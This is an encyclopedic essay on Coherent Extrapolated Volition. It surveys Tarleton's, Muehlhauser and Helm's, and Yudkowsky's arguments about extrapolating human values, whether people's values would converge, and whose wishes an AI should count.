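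Moving to the meta-level therefore shifts moral choices into the design of the extrapolation, so CEV is not neutral between moral theories. It can still be an improvement, because people who disagree about pleasure and rights may agree that a machine should correct their factual mistakes before acting on their wishes. Some errors also become easier to repair. A machine designed only to maximize pleasure would have no reason to change that goal, but if CEV gave slightly too much weight to strong feelings, the extrapolation might still show that people want different weights. An error about whose wishes to consult would be harder to repair, because the people left out would have no say in the correction. Overall, Tarleton's argument gives a good reason to prefer CEV to a single fixed theory.

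### Reception

The paper's readers were mainly people already working on CEV. Muehlhauser's reading list, *Beginning resources for CEV research*, includes it as one of three sources on the proposal itself, along with the 2004 document and Yudkowsky's posts on metaethics. When Muehlhauser and Helm defended a similar approach in 2012, they cited both of Tarleton's conference papers but not his paper on CEV.

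They asked readers to imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles they give it, literally and throughout the universe. If told to maximize pleasure, it might fill space with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience. If the principle were to minimize human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. It might satisfy people's desires by rewiring them to want nothing more than to lie on the ground. Rules would not help much. A machine would work around rules outside its goals as obstacles, and rules within its goals would depend on exact definitions of words like "harm".

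It is less natural to assume the genie would be literal-minded now that language models usually understand loosely worded requests. But Muehlhauser and Helm also argued from psychology that people don't know their own values well enough to state them. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed men pairs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected. Few noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they had not made. One praised a woman's smile, although he had originally picked a solemn face. This is evidence against asking people for a list of values. It also makes extrapolation harder, because the AI can't take people's accounts of their own wishes at face value.

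Muehlhauser and Helm recommended ideal preference theories, which define value by what people would want under better conditions. They started from the fact that people have wishes about their wishes, as when Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. A machine that extrapolated such wishes could act on considered preferences instead of passing ones, and it would leave room for moral progress. They also hoped that extrapolation would remove contradictions, make values simpler and bring different people closer together. These last benefits are less certain. Learning about music, for instance, often gives people more things to care about, so extrapolated values might be more complicated than present ones.

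Muehlhauser and Helm suggested starting with neuroscientists' distinction between a "model-based" system, which evaluates actions by predicting their results, and a "model-free" one, which repeats what has brought rewards before. If people choose inconsistently because the model-free system interferes, researchers might recover a consistent utility function from the model-based system. But this assumes that people would, on reflection, prefer the model-based system's choices, and some might prefer to keep a habit such as helping strangers without calculating the results. Muehlhauser and Helm left open which method of extrapolation to use, and thought the condition about growing up together "especially vulnerable".

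Yudkowsky later came to treat CEV as a more distant goal. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he calls it "rather complicated and meta" and unsuitable for the first advanced AI anyone tries to build. He suggests that the first should probably be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited tasks, and that a project might agree on CEV as the target for its second.

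## Whether extrapolated values would agree, and whose should count

CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so its usefulness depends on how much they would agree. Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about this because of his metaethics, which he set out in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in the summer of 2008. Many critics of CEV also begin with his metaethics.

### What "right" refers to

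In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the word "right" stands for an enormous computation, which covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. Nobody can write it down, because it is too large and people use it without being able to inspect it. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind. A person's present values therefore approximate the morality they would have after hearing every argument, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

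On this view, rightness depends on human minds but is not a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky compared it to the remainder after dividing by five. Imagine people whose brains automatically register this remainder, so that 17 apples look to them, in one respect, like 2 apples. The remainder is not a physical thing attached to the apples, but it is still 2, and someone who sees a 3 is mistaken. Similarly, if a pill made Yudkowsky want to kill people, killing would still be wrong. He might do it, but something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

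Yudkowsky did not expect every possible mind to share the same moral computation, and thought no moral argument would move a paperclip maximizer. He saw "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence" among people, because they have similar brains and rely on similar intuitions about symmetry and simplicity when they argue. For example, three people who find a pie will all think of cutting it into thirds. If one of them is a psychopath who insists on the whole pie, the others may still bargain with him, but Yudkowsky did not count a bargain as agreement about values.

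The step from one person's computation to everyone's is the weakest part of the theory. One commenter imagined two fully informed people, one who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible and one who follows only rules that everyone could follow. They have definite but different meanings for "right", and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Yudkowsky allowed for such cases in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a dialogue he posted that August. One speaker expects most people to agree with her once they know the same facts and have heard the same arguments. But the dialogue also raises the possibility that two people are wrong to think they mean the same thing by "right", since neither can directly inspect their own standards.

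The philosopher Toby Ord pressed Yudkowsky to be more exact. Yudkowsky distinguished a person's current standard, which includes how it would change in response to arguments, from the result of extrapolating it. He admitted that the extrapolation might not lead to a unique set of values, and that somebody has to choose how to carry it out. Ord then described a person whose present values approve of a second set but reject a third, which the second set approves of. "Did two good changes make a bad change?" he asked. A young man in a strict religious community might approve of reading more widely, and the well-read man he became might approve of leaving, which would horrify him now. Yudkowsky's "distance" measures how far such a chain has gone, but doesn't determine where it should stop.

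### The Archimedes test

Yudkowsky thought a sound strategy for Friendly AI should also have turned out well if Archimedes had used it to build one. He reasoned that, on a scale of a billion years, people today may not be much wiser than the ancient Greeks. If Archimedes had written the values of his time into a machine, it might have preserved slavery for ever. A good method would have to lead from his values to conclusions he didn't foresee. That rules out a fixed list of values, including a modern one, and favours extrapolating a long way.

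It is less clear that CEV passes. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that Archimedes, "alone in a spacesuit and thinking", would ever cross the gap to the modern world. If he needed other people to do so, CEV depends heavily on the condition that people "had grown up farther together", which is one of the hardest conditions to predict.

Someone also has to judge what counts as a good outcome. A commenter asked what "wiser" could mean if there is no morality outside human minds. Yudkowsky would answer using the human standards he has. But if the method had led Archimedes, by steps he would have endorsed, to values that neither he nor a modern reader holds, both might call the result a failure. The test is better for finding methods that preserve their builder's mistakes than for choosing the right method among the rest.

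### If a single person's values fail to cohere

Wei Dai, a regular LessWrong contributor, objected in 2011 that a typical person's morality might show no coherence when extrapolated. Under Yudkowsky's theory, "right" would then refer to nothing, but Dai thought the word should still mean something in such a world. He accepted that better definitions of extrapolation or coherence might rescue the general approach.

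Yudkowsky's solution for the AI was to build it "to act where coherence exists and not act where it doesn't". This doesn't help the theory of meaning. An AI can shut itself down, but a person who sees a child on a railway line still has to decide what to do, and presumably means something when they say it would be right to help.

Partial incoherence would be a less serious problem. A person's extrapolated values might settle the question about the child but not how many people should exist. "Right" would then apply clearly to some acts and unclearly to others, as "tall" does to people. Dai's objection is decisive only if the incoherence extends to the easy cases, and he offered it as a possibility.

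### The order of the arguments

A commenter called Marcello had raised a related problem in 2008. Which arguments a person comes to trust may depend on the order in which they hear them, or even on their mood. Two equally careful extrapolations of the same person could then produce different values.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a woman's concern for strangers lies on a scale from 0 to 10, and each argument she hears moves her halfway towards its conclusion. One argument supports 10 and another supports 0. If she starts at 0 and hears the argument for 10 first, she moves to 5 and then back to 2.5. In the opposite order, she stays at 0 and then moves to 5. More reflection doesn't solve this. If she keeps hearing the two arguments alternately, her starting point eventually stops mattering, but she still swings between about 6.7 after the argument for 10 and about 3.3 after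 the argument for 0.

In a later discussion of Marcello's objection, one commenter replied that people would take such effects into account. Most people don't want their values to depend on an accident of timing, so once they knew about it, they would keep reflecting until they reached something stable. The woman in the model might notice that she was swinging and settle on 5. That would be reasonable, but neither argument gives her a reason to choose the midpoint, and another person might trust whichever argument seemed stronger on first hearing.

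The LessWrong user orthonormal imagined a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano living comfortably together and discussing what an AI should do until a large supermajority supports a plan. Small changes in the set-up might lead to different plans, but orthonormal would be fairly happy with one chosen at random. This is a good reply for someone who mainly wants to avoid a universe of paperclips, but it requires confidence that bad outcomes are rare, and order effects can make that hard to check.

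### What remains without false beliefs

Many people's values also depend on their beliefs about the world. Suppose a man is honest because he thinks God is watching him. If an AI removes that belief from its model of him, he may still value honesty for its own sake, or he may have only the desires that the belief restrained. In the second case, correcting his errors would make his extrapolated wishes worse by his own present standards and most other people's.

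Believers in CEV tend to expect that correcting people's errors would make their values more alike. In the comments on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant denied that all human values would converge on reflection. Another replied that Catholicism would not survive reflection, because it is false, so the extrapolated wishes of a Catholic and of a utilitarian who values only pleasure need not conflict. If that is right, reflection would remove one source of disagreement, but the former Catholic might still value different things from the utilitarian.

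CEV has some protection against ending up with raw drives, because it depends on who we wish we were as well as what we would know. A man who wants to be honest can keep that wish after losing his religious reason for it. *The Meaning of Right* similarly argues that no general principle requires people to do what evolution programmed them to do, and that they can examine an impulse in light of everything else they value and reject it.

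This protects only people who have such wishes about themselves. Mike Blume, another commenter, asked whether a petty thief's extrapolated volition would really be that he should not have Blume's iPod. He asked the same about a father who wants his daughter's genitals cut. Yudkowsky told him to imagine that the thief had read the whole Library of Congress, and that the father knew the lives his daughter could lead as fully as if he had lived them himself. He conceded that this "might or might not imply full empathy". Without full empathy, a thief might understand exactly how it feels to lose an iPod and still want to take one.

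The AI corrects only its model of people, and one critic argued that the actual people would keep their old values and be miserable in a world designed for their better-informed selves. A defender answered that people's extrapolated wishes would include limits on how quickly the AI acted on those wishes. For example, if someone wants the wrong box, the AI could let them open it before offering the right one, unless opening it would kill them.

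### Whose wishes to include

Some people's wishes may remain abhorrent to others even after extrapolation. If one person's values differ irreconcilably from those of the ten others in her group, she should expect to dislike what the group's extrapolated volition recommends. Judged by her own values, an AI that extrapolated only her would be better. Suppose Alice, on reflection, would give Ben's wishes a quarter of the weight. An AI that served only Alice would do the same, while one that served them equally would give Ben's wishes half. Ben can make the same argument for an AI that serves only him.

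This is a good reason to doubt that anyone includes all of humanity out of pure preference, but it is also a reason to include everyone. If each group tries to build an AI for itself, the groups will fight over who gets there first, and most will lose. One commenter said he would sooner trust a builder who admitted preferring his own volition but included everyone for the sake of cooperation than one who claimed to have no such preference.

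Others suggested extrapolating only the values of the AI's developers. A small group of similar people would probably agree on more, and if they cared about everyone else, the result would respect everyone else. But outsiders would have to trust that the developers cared about them, and if Tarleton was right in 2007 about how much small groups could do alone, outsiders would have reason to worry about being left out.

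A more cautious proposal would have the AI act only on wishes that every extrapolated person shares, such as the wish for humanity to continue. But some people say they want humanity to die out, and others look forward to the end of the world for religious reasons. The proposal's defender expected these people to change their minds with better information, and thought the AI would do nothing if they didn't. A critic pointed out that this holds only if the procedure works. If its designers made a mistake, the AI might wrongly find unanimous support for something terrible and do it.

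In Arbital's version of coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would do what most existing humans would predictably want, so a few people who hoped for extinction could not block everything. Animals and future generations would matter only as far as existing people cared about them. Another critic wants each person to have a real say over any preference that concerns her, because she might have reason to fear a majority's settled wish about how to treat her.

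We can still only guess how much people would agree on. Carlsmith has asked whether the argument for fragility also applies between humans. People resemble one another far more than they resemble a paperclip maximizer, but that may not be enough if the AI pursues each person's values to the extreme. *CEV*, a LessWrong post, argues that people's ideas of who they wish they were differ more than their everyday choices do, so that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes". One suggestion was to extrapolate from what people agree on now, but present agreement often rests on shared mistakes, as when two of three villagers want to keep a poisoned well open.

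People seem more likely to agree on preventing disasters than on what to build, because even those with very different hopes for the future mostly need to be alive to pursue them. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It also suggests a working CEV might do much less than its supporters imagined.

Choosing whose values to include also means choosing the date at which to take them. Tom McCabe asked whether an AI should consult people's old values or their new ones if some outside power rewired everyone to enjoy murder. Tarleton's single extrapolation would protect people from later tampering, but it would also ignore changes they had chosen for themselves, unless the first extrapolation allowed for such changes.

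### Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in 2011

In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser argued on LessWrong that too much depended on one man's moral philosophy. He called CEV a good research proposal but said that neither it nor the metaethics behind it was obviously correct, and he wanted critics to publish their arguments. For instance, he asked why an AI should start from human values when it might consider every reason for action, including those of other intelligent species. Yudkowsky asked how a computer program would enumerate all reasons for action. Muehlhauser suggested that the program could study the motives of each creature it met, but said this was only an example and not his own view.

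He also passed on a worry from the philosopher Richard Chappell that Yudkowsky's theory relied on a semantic trick. In Chappell's summary, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", and it means this because the speaker, suitably idealized, values X, Y and Z. The theory can then deny that killing would become right if the speaker's desires changed. But it also lets each speaker be certain, without looking at the world, that their own deepest values are the right ones, which seems too easy.

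Muehlhauser included Tarleton in a list of people who had raised concerns about CEV, citing his 2010 paper and describing it as a comparison of CEV with an alternative. The list makes Tarleton sound more critical than he was, since the paper recommends CEV.

Yudkowsky thought he had resolved the main confusion about what kind of thing rightness is, although he admitted that only some readers had understood him. For him the main open question was how to construe an extrapolated volition from "the giant mess that is a human mind", which he called a moral question rather than a metaethical one. This question includes most of the difficulties critics had raised, including how far to extrapolate and which order of arguments to use. One commenter who accepted the metaethics still complained that it skipped "how to weight and reconcile conflicting preferences". So Muehlhauser was right that much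 remained unsettled, even if Yudkowsky was right about what moral words mean.

Another reader proposed starting with Pac-Man, the video-game character who eats fruit and runs from ghosts. By watching many games, a program could infer that he likes fruit and dislikes dying, and then predict what he would do if he knew where the ghosts were. This is much like predicting which box Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Someone then suggested a Pac-Man whose basic values could change when he heard moral arguments. A program extrapolating that Pac-Man's values would also need to decide which arguments he should hear, and in what order.

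Muehlhauser hoped to have answers in fifteen years. Fourteen years later, in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Wei Dai was still trying to persuade people not to rely on their own solutions. He wanted them to ask why they could not convince most others if they were right, but he doubted that even this would change many minds.

### Tarleton's later remarks

Tarleton's LessWrong comments from late 2025 include advice to avoid "figuring out ethics in crunch time" and instead work out how to pass the question to "something-like-CEV or a long reflection", or how to gain time to do so. The advice is probably his own, but he could have been quoting it.

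In the long reflection, an idea of Toby Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill, humanity would first make itself safe from immediate catastrophe and then take its time deciding what to do with the future. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends much the same order. It favours handing the future to a process that allows for moral growth, but says researchers first have to learn how to point an AI at any goal at all.

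If the remark is Tarleton's, he kept the central idea of his 2010 paper, that builders should hand over the choice of values instead of making it themselves. But he had become less particular about the method, since a long reflection could let people do the thinking rather than have a machine predict their conclusions. That would avoid some prediction errors, but it would require a long period of safety, which CEV was partly meant to make unnecessary.

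Either method has to distinguish what people really want from what others have pressured them into wanting. Tarleton took part in a discussion of this problem in about early 2025. The background was *preference inversion*, which describes primate groups where a dominant male punishes other males for showing desire, so they have to act uninterested. Threats can make humans go further and adopt the pretence as their own view. Someone might therefore sincerely endorse a value on reflection because of a past threat.

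One proposal in the discussion defined a person's real preferences as those that are "reflectively stable absent coercive pressure". The person answering Tarleton doubted that anyone could measure this. Some preferences survive very good reflection but not the ordinary kind, because reflecting is hard and people are bad at it. A life without any coercive pressure is also impossible, so someone has to decide which pressures to leave in. A child's wish to eat sweets all day, for example, is not obviously more authentic than the restraint that adults teach. These doubts were not Tarleton's, but they apply to both methods he favoured, because people who reflect together for a long time will put pressure on one another, and so will the people in an AI's model of how humanity might have grown up.
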